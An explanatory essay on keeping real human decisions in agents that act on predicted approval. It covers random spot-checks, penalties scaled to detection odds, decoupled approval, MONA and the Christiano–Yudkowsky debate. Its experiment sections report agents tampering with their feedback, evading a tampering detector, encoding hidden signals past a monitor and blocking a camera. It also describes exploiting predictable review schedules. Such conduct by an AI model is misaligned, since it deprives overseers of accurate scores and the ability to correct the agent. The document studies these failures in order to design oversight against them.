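# Keeping actual human decisions in the loop of agents that act on predicted approval

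## What it means to act on predicted approval

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages or paying invoices. Users who check every action save little time, but if they check none, they learn about the bad ones only afterwards. In one family of designs, the agent estimates what a particular person would say about an action, acts on that estimate, and asks the real person only occasionally. That person, or a group such as a committee, is the overseer. The agent's estimate of the overseer's answer is the predicted approval, and the part of the system that produces it is the predictor.

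Suppose a city uses such an agent for its purchasing. The agent makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, about 2,700 a day, such as which road salt to order, whether to renew a software licence, and which garage should service the ambulances. The overseer, the city's head of procurement, can review only a small fraction of them, but the city wants the purchases to be ones she would approve of.

### Choosing by expected rating

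Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described the purest version of the idea in 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a wiki for explaining technical ideas). He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, the agent picks

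a* = argmax over a of E[r(a)],

where r(a) is the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give action a after long thought, and E is the agent's expectation given what it knows. An agent that follows this rule is an approval-directed agent. If the city's agent expects ratings of 0.62, 0.81 and 0.45 for three garages, the garage at 0.81 gets the ambulances, and nobody has asked the head of procurement anything.

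The usual alternative is an agent that pursues a goal. The city might write down "keep the ambulances running at the lowest cost", and the agent would then rank garages by how well each serves that goal. But a goal stated this way leaves out other considerations. Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Human in counterfactual loop*, describes a trading system that buys whatever it predicts will be worth more a day later. This rule doesn't account for the possibility that a court or a bank has frozen the asset, or that buying it might cause legal or political trouble. An approval-directed agent would not make such a purchase if it predicted that the overseer would object, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

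An agent (Arthur) that acts on the predicted approval of a human (Hugh) is limited by that human's foresight. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano concedes that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the lesser of his ability and Hugh's. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he calls this the common drawback of all designs that serve a user's short-term preferences, though he also thinks it is part of what makes them robust. The limit is looser if Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action given days to think, assistants and powerful computers, which the real Hugh doesn't need to have at hand.

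How the overseer uses the rating scale can change what the agent does. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh give lower ratings to risks Arthur had no way to rule out, or rate a wrong crossing far lower than needless caution. If Hugh rates needless caution 0.995 instead of 0, staying put has an expected rating of about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur stays. A real person who answers only yes or no cannot show how much worse one mistake is than the other.

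Christiano expected errors in such a system to be mild. An apathetic overseer would get a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to pursue it hard and hide the evidence. He argues for this but offers no measurements. He was more guarded about the version in which the agent learns approval purely from labelled examples, which he thought promising but would not have wanted to use where the stakes were high.

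A more recent defence is that approval-direction judges plans by the overseer's current views. An agent that tried to maximise the approval it later receives could do well by deceiving the overseer. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, follows the researcher Abram Demski in describing approval-direction as a way to avoid this. The plan "mislead the head of procurement" is judged by her current views, before anyone has misled her, and she would rate it badly. But Byrnes adds that an advanced agent might need billions or trillions of such evaluations, so no actual person could provide them. A learned substitute has to provide them instead, and he leaves open what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's.

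### Four kinds of supervision

Christiano places his proposal beside three familiar kinds of supervision. The labels were already current in the debate over autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch used them in a 2012 report. Applied to the city, the four kinds look like this:

- Fully autonomous: the system operates without human supervision. The agent places every order and nobody looks.
- Human in the loop: the system does what a person tells it to do. The head of procurement decides each order.
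- Human on the loop: a person watches the system and may override it. Orders go out unless she steps in.
- Human in the counterfactual loop: the system consults a person with a very small probability each time it acts, and does what it predicts the person would have told it if it had consulted them.

In the last of these, the system flips a biased coin before each decision. The coin comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, which for the city would mean about ten heads a year. The overseer receives the case with its context and gives feedback only if the coin comes up heads. Whatever the result, the system predicts the feedback she would eventually give on heads and acts on that prediction. The feedback is called "counterfactual" because in nearly every case the consultation never happens. When it does happen, her actual feedback may arrive long after the purchase, so it need not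 affect that purchase.

A system can be labeled "human on the loop" and still have very little human supervision. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with this label as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

Products now on the market mix the four kinds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites a review by Michael and Roesner of five commercial agents, which often made users choose between burdensome manual approvals and permission decisions by a language model. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that automates approval. Some routine actions pass automatically, and a classifier judges the rest before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver". When it blocks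 an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user. Auto mode is now the default on several Anthropic plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

In Claude Code, one model proposes an action and the classifier only screens it. Nothing searches for the action with the highest expected rating, so Claude Code is not an approval-directed agent in Christiano's full sense. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models also includes something closer to predicted disapproval. Under that guidance, the models should avoid actions that the people they answer to have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked". They should also work from a best guess of what those people currently want, and check in when uncertain.

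### Why predict, and why still ask

The most obvious reason to predict approval is to save people's time. If the office of the head of procurement spent ten minutes on each purchase, a million purchases would take about 167,000 hours, which is roughly what a hundred people work in a year. With a human in the counterfactual loop, one person can oversee many machines at once.

Delay is a separate problem, because a system may need to act in seconds on a question that would take a person hours, particularly if that person first has to work out what the machine was doing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, make a similar case about personal data. An agent that books a flight may need several pieces of a user's information, and asking permission for each one would undo the automation the user wanted. They propose an assistant that learns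 from a user's earlier permission decisions and predicts the next ones.

Christiano's other reason is that the overseer answers so few questions that she can spend a long time on each one. She might spend a whole day on a single order for school laptops, calling the schools and reading the warranty. The predictor then estimates the answer she would reach after a day's work, and the agent can use such estimates for thousands of orders that would otherwise each get a few seconds of her attention. The extra time could even allow the overseer to be a large group. Christiano mentions a democracy in the loop as the extreme case, "though there would be a few practical issues".

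The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, gave $50,000 to a project on the idea (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). Christiano's project summary, which the institute republished as *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), presents the idea as a middle way between actually involving a human in each decision and pursuing a goal with no oversight. It describes two ways the approach could fail. The system might predict the operator wrongly and cause harm, or the decisions might be too complex for the operator to reason about unaided, in which case even a perfect prediction of her answer would be worth little.

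On Arbital, Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the probability of consulting a person above zero. One is that people need practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. He considers this a weak requirement because it applies to the person and not to each machine. Someone who carefully reviews a few decisions a day, or even a month, could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines.

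The overseer's actual decisions also serve as training data. A capable predictor can learn much of what it needs from indirect evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect the speaker to object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen examples of dropped boxes. A weak predictor lacks the background knowledge to make such inferences and may need regular answers from the real overseer, though many similar systems can share those answers.

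Both reasons concern the quality of the predictions, not the head of procurement's right to make the decision. Christiano allows that a predictor able to handle more extreme hypotheticals might not need a real person at all, though others dispute this.

### Where a real answer enters

Real decisions can enter the city's purchasing at three points.

A spot-check is a real human judgment on a decision picked at random from all those the agent makes. For example, the decision might be an order for 400 school laptops that left the warehouse on Monday. On Thursday, the head of procurement studies the file and concludes that she would have refused the order because the supplier offers no repairs.

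Ratification means that a person actually accepts or rejects the agent's predicted choice or plan before it takes effect. The city might require it for a five-year road maintenance contract, or for all of next winter's purchasing plan. The agent drafts what it expects the person to accept, then waits for an answer. Christiano gives a reason for a step like this in his essay on approval-directed agents, also on Arbital. He writes that in high-stakes settings Hugh, the overseer, should sometimes make Arthur, the agent, consult him even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows.

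A veto is a real person's power to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. For example, the agent might post each order above a certain value for review and wait 24 hours before paying. If no one objects in that time, the order goes through, whereas ratification would require someone to approve it first.

Her answers can affect decisions in two ways. With direct influence, her real answer settles the case she was asked about, so if she refuses the road contract, the city does not sign it. With influence through learning, her real answer changes the predictor, and so changes later decisions. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares influence through learning to ordinary machine learning, in which developers label examples, train a system on them and deploy it. The difference is that someone keeps labelling a small random share of cases after deployment,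 each after the system has decided it, and the labels go back into training. Her refusal on Thursday does not reverse the laptop purchase, but if the predictor learns from it that she objects to equipment without a repair service, the refusal could still change thousands of orders for printers, pumps and defibrillators.

A decision can take effect through both routes, but it doesn't have to. The predictor also learns from her refusal of the road contract only if the city has arranged to send it her answer. The laptop refusal has no effect if it is only filed.

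A human step is a formality if no answer the person could give would change either the case at hand or later conduct. For example, the head of procurement might sign a monthly list of orders that have already been paid, which a clerk then archives. One can test a step by imagining the opposite answer and tracing what would have gone differently. A step where someone has approved a long run of purchases is not necessarily a formality, since a refusal might have stopped any one of them.

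When the real answer matches the prediction, the current purchase goes the same way whether or not anyone asked. The designs differ in what the agent does when the two don't match. Suppose the predictor put the chance of a yes to the winter plan at 95%, and she says no. The agent might drop the plan, or lower its estimate for every contract of that type. It might also treat her answer as noise, or keep sending back the same plan with one line changed until she gives in.

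## Random spot-checks

Christiano's coin flip has a 0.001% chance of heads, so about ten of the city's million purchases a year go to the head of procurement for a real answer. For every purchase, the predictor estimates what she would answer if the coin came up heads, and the developers later retrain it on her actual answers.

The condition "if the coin came up heads" makes the prediction testable. When a file reaches her, the city can compare her answer with the estimate, but nobody can test an estimate of what she would say about a purchase she will never see. As Christiano notes on Arbital, the estimate is an ordinary conditional prediction so long as the predictor cannot foresee the flip.

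Suppose the predictor had estimated a 90% chance that she would approve the 400 school laptops. After her refusal, retraining lowers the estimate for similar orders. If the training data contain only the word "no", the predictor might lower its estimates for laptops, for that supplier, or for any order of 400 items. A written reason, such as the lack of a repair service, would narrow down which orders count as similar.

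### Late checks and held checks

In a late check, the order goes ahead and she reviews it afterwards, so her answer influences the agent only through learning. In a held check, the order waits for her answer and the agent carries out her instruction, so she also has direct influence over that purchase.

Christiano's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* describes a check in which the system, with some probability, holds back its answer to a question while the overseer examines it. The overseer can ask the same system smaller questions, such as whether a supplier repairs laptops, and then scores the original answer. The procedure then picks one of the smaller questions at random, and the overseer examines its answer in the same way. The system therefore can't count on careless answers to these questions going unnoticed. The overseer can also tell the agent to go ahead before the check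 is finished, which matters if the agent is ordering something urgent, such as an ambulance part.

A late check lets the overseer see how things turn out before she scores them. In Christiano's example of a building, she can hold back the score until it is clear whether the building serves its purpose or collapses. But he warns that the longer she waits, the more likely it is that a high-scoring plan is one that interferes with the scoring, for instance by getting her replaced with "a more agreeable rater". He suggests that a second AI system help her judge early whether a plan is safe, leaving only its effectiveness to be judged later.

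### What a given rate can catch

If the chance of a check is p, and the agent makes a certain type of error n times a year, the chance that at least one of those errors gets checked is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance of a check and 100 errors a year, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows what three rates of checking would mean for the city. Its last column assumes that the head of procurement disagrees with the prediction in 5% of cases.

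| Chance of a check | Checks a year | Reviewing time at ten minutes each | Chance of checking a 100-a-year error at least once | Purchases changed directly by held checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | under 2 hours | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours | 9.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 63% | 500 |

At the 1% rate, reviewing is a full-time job, and it directly changes at most 0.05% of purchases. Late checks directly change none. So nearly all of the effect of spot-checks has to come from what the predictor learns. If 5,000 orders a year go to suppliers without a repair service, she reviews about 50 of them at a 1% rate, and a predictor that picks up the pattern could change the other 4,950.

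At Christiano's example rate, the city would learn little from its own checks. An error that occurs 100 times a year would go unchecked for about a thousand years on average. The rate makes more sense if the predictor already understands people well, or if many users share the answers. A thousand cities with the same agent would supply 10,000 answers a year. However, a refusal in one city is only indirect evidence of what the overseer in another would want.

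Spot-checks also measure how often the predictor is wrong. With 10,000 random checks and a true disagreement rate of 5%, the city's estimate would usually fall within about half a percentage point of the truth. Ten checks a year are much less informative, since at the same 5% rate they would find no disagreements in about 60% of years. Even if she disagreed with a quarter of the agent's purchases, they would find none in about one year in eighteen.

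These calculations assume that she recognises every bad purchase she sees, but reviewers miss some. Some problems are also invisible in a single file. Yudkowsky (2015), replying to Christiano on Arbital, pointed out that when the system really consults a person, that person has not seen the previous 99 questions, which the system only simulated asking. An order for paving stones may look fine on its own even if the previous 99 orders have made the city dependent on one quarry. A spot-check could reveal this only if the agent included that history in the file.

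### Repeated errors and single disasters

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano compares two kinds of guarantee about a trained system's performance. A batch guarantee covers new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. He thinks people can almost never rely on it rigorously, because the world changes after training. The city might train on last year's purchases and then face new suppliers and a fuel shortage. An online guarantee means that, on any sequence of cases, the predictor's total performance will come close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, such as all the strategies a person could carry out.

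Spot-checks suit the online approach because people keep providing labels. On Arbital, Christiano argues that if the learner can't predict which cases will be checked, the cases people label can't differ noticeably from the ones they don't. A learner that behaves well on checked purchases must then behave well on unchecked ones too, at least on average.

Online prediction guarantees allow a number of mistakes that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors in the comparison class. Suppose, for example, that there are a million candidate rules for predicting what the head of procurement will accept, and one is always right. The predictor follows the majority of the remaining rules. Each time a check reveals a mistake, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the predictor discards them. Halving a million 20 times leaves less than one, so checks can reveal at most 20 mistakes.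 If the city checks 1% of purchases at random, each revealed mistake stands for about 100 actual ones, so the expected total is at most about 2,000. If it checks 0.001%, the limit is about 2 million mistakes, which gives no protection because the city makes only half that many purchases in a year. In the worst case, checking a thousandth as often leads to a thousand times as many mistakes, though real predictors draw on much more than the results of these checks and may do far better.

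Even a good total gives little information about when the mistakes happen. Christiano makes this point in *Handling adversarial errors*, and his piece on online guarantees gives an extreme example. A predictor that is far better than people at forecasting some trivial detail, such as the minute at which deliveries arrive, could use that advantage to offset being completely wrong about every important contract. Its total would still be as good as a person's. He considers this very unnatural behaviour. To rule it out, he suggests comparing the predictor with improved versions of itself, such as a team in which a person takes over the important decisions.

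Irreversible mistakes are harder for spot-checks to handle. Suppose the agent is about to sign a fifty-year lease with no exit clause, something it has never done before. At a 1% check rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews the decision. A check after signing could only help with later leases. A check that holds the signing until someone reviews it could stop the mistake, but only if this decision is selected.

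Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying everything. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of the sum. Small risks therefore compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds.

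They show that in general a learner must either keep asking a human mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard online methods, the learner can bring both how far it falls short of the mentor and how often it asks towards zero over time. It asks when a case is unfamiliar rather than at random, and the proof assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one case is probably safe in similar ones. The fifty-year lease would prompt a question because the agent had seen nothing like it.

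### Who picks the cases, and who knows

Some cases should be picked for review at random, even if the agent already asks about unfamiliar ones, because an agent that picks its own cases will leave out the errors it is confident about. The predictor gave the laptop order a 90% chance of approval, so an agent that referred only its doubtful purchases would never have sent it in. Training can make this worse if the agent's score depends on the reviews it receives, because the agent can raise its score by submitting purchases that are easy to approve. The disagreement rate among purchases the agent chose is also not a reliable estimate of the rate among the others.

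The city can let the agent ask its own questions and also spot-check decisions at random, as long as it keeps the agent's questions separate from the random sample. It can check expensive contracts more often than stationery purchases, provided it sets the sampling rates by a fixed rule and accounts for them when it calculates averages.

The agent must also be unable to tell which purchases the city will check. Otherwise it could behave well in those cases and differently in the rest, and retraining on the answers would never correct the difference. Recent language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and *Propensities Please* (2026) found that models behaved differently depending on whether they believed someone was monitoring them.

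For late checks, the simplest precaution is to make the draw after the agent has acted, so that it has nothing to detect when it acts. For held checks, the draw can come after the agent has committed to a proposal. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need cryptographic random numbers for this. Office routines could be a bigger problem. If the head of procurement reviews only orders placed during working hours, an agent could learn that nobody checks on Saturday nights.

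Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the agent's output should not influence the answer it is tested against. Reviewers can see the question, but they should not see the system's output until the comparison. For the laptops, this would mean giving her the schools' request and the bids, letting her choose a supplier, and only then showing her the agent's choice. A blind review takes more work than rating a finished order, but the agent can't sway her with a persuasive justification.

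Dai originally thought that cheating would be impossible if only a simple, secure program ever saw the system's output. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the comparison still takes place on a physical machine, which a capable system might interfere with. Dai came to agree that there was a difficulty. A system that aims to match the real answer and one that aims for a good recorded score behave identically in every check where no interference happens, so those checks can't distinguish them. Christiano replied that the usual training methods don't push a system towards such interference. He saw the remaining question as what the system has internally learned to aim for, which random selection can't settle.

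### Making rare checks count

Suppose the agent can split a large order into small ones to get around the rule that large contracts go to tender. If nobody notices, it earns a training reward of 1. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty for getting caught is F, splitting the order has an expected reward of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × F,

which is negative only if F is greater than (1 − q)/q. At a 1% detection rate, the penalty has to exceed 99. At 0.001%, it has to exceed 99,999. If the reviewer notices only half of the split orders she checks, the figures roughly double.

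Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* builds a training method on this principle, which it traces to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders's example is an agent that writes essays using a library so large that the supervisor can read only a small part of it. The supervisor compares each essay with a random selection of the books. For any plagiarised essay, some selection would expose the copying, so the chance of detection is above zero. A penalty inversely proportional to that chance makes knowingly plagiarising a losing choice for the agent.

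The method has side effects when the agent isn't sure what counts as forbidden. An agent trying to avoid accidental plagiarism would write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because its essay might happen to resemble one of the many books on Shakespeare. It would also gain by choosing actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find. Saunders proposes adjusting the penalty for each action to the chance of detection. He concedes that nobody would know that chance exactly and suggests using a cautious lower estimate.

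Huge penalties also weaken the guarantees from online learning. *Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that standard methods often allow losses proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 99,999, that gap is 100,000.

Christiano's agents avoid much of this problem because of how they are scored. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the developers train the learner to choose the action that would get the highest score given that the operator reviews it. Unreviewed actions earn nothing, so the penalty doesn't have to cancel out gains from the other 99% of cases. The penalty needed depends only on how often the operator misses split orders she reviews, not on how often she checks. If she spots half of them, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough. But this works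 only if training produces an agent that makes every choice as if it will be reviewed.

The incentive to manipulate also depends on how honest work is scored. In his piece on online learning, Christiano suggests giving honest long-term plans a nearly maximal score and detected manipulation a very low one. On a scale from −1 to 1, if honesty scores 0.99 and detected manipulation scores −1, manipulation has the higher expected score only if its chance of going unnoticed is better than 99.5%.

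Developers already audit agents during training, mostly with software. The report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of language models from Xiaomi, describes regular reviews of completed agent runs, alongside an automated grader that sets the reward to zero for any run it confirms as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, but this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. By Saunders's reasoning, a reward of zero is a weak deterrent unless cheating is caught often or honest runs earn nearly as much as undetected cheating.

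### A second learner that calls the operator

*Concrete approval-directed agents* also proposes saving the operator's time by training a second learner to look for bad proposals. Learner A proposes an action, and in 99% of cases the system carries it out. In the other 1%, learner B sees the proposal first and can challenge it. If B lets it pass, the action goes ahead and B gets a payoff of 0. If B challenges it, the system calls the operator, who scores A for the proposal and B for the challenge, each at plus or minus 1. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

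B would look at 10,000 city purchases a year. If it challenged 5% of them, the head of procurement would read 500 files instead of 10,000. While she decides, she can consult further copies of the same kind of agent. B gets the chance to challenge every action these copies take, because a fault in their advice could distort her judgment.

Because she reviews only the purchases that B challenges, she never sees the ones it lets pass. The payoffs make this worse. If B thinks a challenge has probability q of being justified, its expected payoff from challenging is q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above one half. B would therefore not challenge a contract that it considers 40% likely to be bad. The city could reward B more for a justified challenge than it penalizes B for an unjustified one, or send her some of the purchases that B let pass. Unless she sees some of those purchases,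 the disagreement rate among her cases would reflect what B chooses to challenge rather than how well the agent buys.

Christiano hopes that the operator, with this help, can judge proposals as well as if she were as clever as her assistants, and that A can't learn to make bad proposals that withstand criticism. He is cautious about both hopes. The operator can fix weaknesses in the reviewing process after seeing them exploited, but for some problems even a few failures would be too many. He had earlier recommended that a less intelligent program filter everything A and B say to the operator, but dropped the idea after concluding that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter. He remarked that this might be a bad omen.

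### When an order can influence its own review

Another weakness of a late check is that she reviews the order after it has taken effect. If a supplier includes a gift for the procurement office, the gift may put her in a generous mood. If she then rates the order highly, training teaches the agent to place more orders that come with gifts.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a way around this. Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. In the city, the agent would place the order that came with the gift while the head of procurement rated a different proposal for the same need. If her true rating of the proposal is d and her good mood adds c, the agent receives d + c. Because the agent drew the proposal separately from the order, the extra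 c benefits all proposals equally on average, and the order with the gift gains no advantage. The proof assumes that c is the same whatever she is rating, so it wouldn't cover a gift that made her favour one supplier.

The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the score the agent receives as feedback, so the agent can push the blocks apart and receive a false score. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and received scores differed by more than a fixed threshold. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions, tampered in 78% of episodes and hardly did the task, with an average return of 1.0. An agent trained on approval of the actions it took tampered in 18% of episodes and had a return of 13.4. With decoupled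 approval, tampering fell to 6% and the return was 13.7. The measure also counted 6% of episodes as tampering for an agent whose feedback could not be corrupted, so decoupling removed about as much tampering as the measure could detect. With a second learning algorithm, tampering was somewhat more frequent, at 26% without decoupling and 12% with it.

Most of the improvement came from scoring each action on approval alone, before decoupling. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across the blocks on their route, but they didn't seek the blocks out. The researchers also added a penalty from a trained tampering detector. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. No people took part in these experiments, since a neural network supplied the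 approval.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) later applied the same idea to language models. It addresses reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, and particularly hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for everything that follows from it. MONA instead gives each step only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The agent then has no incentive to set up a trick that would be rewarded only several steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

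They tested the method in three settings:

- In a programming task, a model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.
- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, whereas cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor didn't catch it. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
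- In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two. The MONA agent pushed in one.

Automated graders and computed scores supplied the approval, so the experiments didn't test how well people would do the job. The method also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that lists the expected test answers. The researchers expect the method to reduce performance, because an agent trained this way won't learn strategies that are excellent but make no sense to the overseer. They don't recommend it for current systems.

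In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that carried them led to better outcomes and so to higher approval. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, without using its real consequences. This conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that the overseer wait and see how a plan turns out. If the head of procurement scores the laptop order after a year of use, she learns whether the batteries last, but she also rewards anything the agent did to make the order look successful. Scoring the file as it stood on Monday avoids this but ignores how the batteries perform. She could still consider the batteries when she judges later orders, though outcomes would then still have some influence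 on approval.

In a deployed system, most of the approval would have to come from a predictor, which is less reliable than the approval in these experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt to measure the difference in the grid world. In the data released with the original work, a neural network with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best resulting agent never hacked either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. The trials were small, mostly with one run per setting and at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the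 absence of hacking may only mean that the learned approval was too weak to teach it anything.

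## Whether a predicted person can replace a real one

In December 2015, Christiano debated predicted oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. They were commenting on *Task-directed AGI*, an Arbital page about AI systems that carry out one limited order at a time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. Yudkowsky pictured a genie that takes an order, describes its plan and the likely consequences for people to check, does the job with few side effects, and waits for the next order. Christiano thought little would be lost if the genie predicted most of what people would tell it instead of asking them.

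### Turning a genie into a pseudo-genie

Christiano's construction starts with an AI that behaves safely when it consults people. A second version, which Christiano called a pseudo-genie, usually predicts how a person would respond wherever the first would ask them something or give them the chance to step in, and acts on that prediction. It actually asks only rarely, as in the counterfactual loop. If the city's original agent asked the head of procurement which garages to consider, then how much to spend, and then whether to sign, the pseudo-genie would usually predict all three answers, basing each later prediction on the earlier ones.

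He had a practical reason for the conversion. A genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, and that person may need help from other AI systems. Suppose each person has to ask AI advisers ten questions before answering one, and an adviser has to consult a person before each reply. One decision then takes ten more human answers at the first level, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third.

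Christiano's weak claim is that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. If every prediction is accurate, the pseudo-genie receives the same inputs as the original and so behaves the same way.

Yudkowsky replied on 31 December that this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, the conversion must not let the system show people new proposals that it picked because they would say yes. He also noted that a predictor might model someone in so much detail that the model could suffer, and the claim holds only if that doesn't count as a catastrophe. People would also have to answer the same way whether or not they had lived through the earlier rounds.

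### Rounds that nobody lived through

When the original genie asks its hundredth question, the person answering remembers the other 99, but someone who is called only rarely, as in the paving-stone example, may have answered none of them. The predictor could therefore estimate either what the head of procurement would say if it called her today or what she would say if she had dealt with all 99 earlier questions herself. The weak claim depends on the second estimate, because the original genie would have received that answer, but the coin flips only produce answers of the first kind.

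Christiano had already said that the user of a pseudo-genie would need to behave slightly differently. For instance, she could begin by reading the history of the case. His designs leave her time to do this, but she would still be reading about decisions she never made.

A bolder option is to predict what a person would say after training or experience they haven't had. In his original design on Arbital, Christiano suggests that a capable predictor could estimate what "Bob" would say if someone had trained him to oversee the system. It could also estimate what the head of procurement would say if she had been through 99 real rounds. The city could test such estimates only by occasionally having her handle a whole series of decisions herself, which would take far more of her time than a single spot-check.

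### How bad the mistake would have to be

Even the best predictor makes mistakes, so Christiano conceded that it wasn't obvious how much the weak claim mattered. His strong claim is that if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or if the original genie would have failed too.

His example was an order that would kill the person who gave it. He expected a pseudo-genie to predict such an order only in unusual circumstances, because knowing that people don't want to die takes no subtle grasp of human values. He asked whether it was much harder to know that people don't want to lose control of their machines. He thought most errors about what people want would lead to actions that, for a while, weren't quite what they wanted. He was worried about failures in which a capable system works hard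 towards a goal that no person has, and he saw no reason why a wrong prediction would cause one.

He set aside one exception, the possibility that the system would come to expect that it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human. It could then make predictions that would look absurd to anyone outside.

Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because he expected the first safe AIs to be poor at predicting people. He imagined asking an AI to make a burrito. The AI could try to avoid side effects, and report any large ones it expected, without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this AI was plausibly much easier to build than one that could predict human judgments of every kind.

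Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without making similarly good predictions about its user, because avoiding harm depends on what the user would regard as harm. If he is right, any genie worth converting already has most of the ability the conversion requires. Yudkowsky's view implies instead that people could build a safe genie long before they could safely stop answering its questions.

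### What a more capable AI would still lack

Christiano also claimed that a "strictly superhuman" AI would have no reason to involve actual people. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario needed people only for abilities that early AI lacks, especially reasoning about other people. Once an AI was better than people at this too, it could predict what they would contribute.

Yudkowsky replied that people also contribute dispositions, which an AI doesn't acquire just by becoming more capable. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because, by his present values, the result would be terrible. By the same logic, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would refuse to have that goal replaced. More intelligence doesn't change the goals of either, whereas an AI that misunderstood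 general relativity would probably correct the mistake as it improved.

Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of some attitudes to evidence and risk, such as how readily someone gives in to blackmail or to a Pascal's mugging. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't completely rule out.

Christiano answered that prediction almost avoids this problem. Whether the head of procurement gives in to blackmail is a fact about her, and a predictor can learn it without sharing her disposition. But he conceded that the predictions still depend on the predictor's prior, what it assumes before seeing any evidence.

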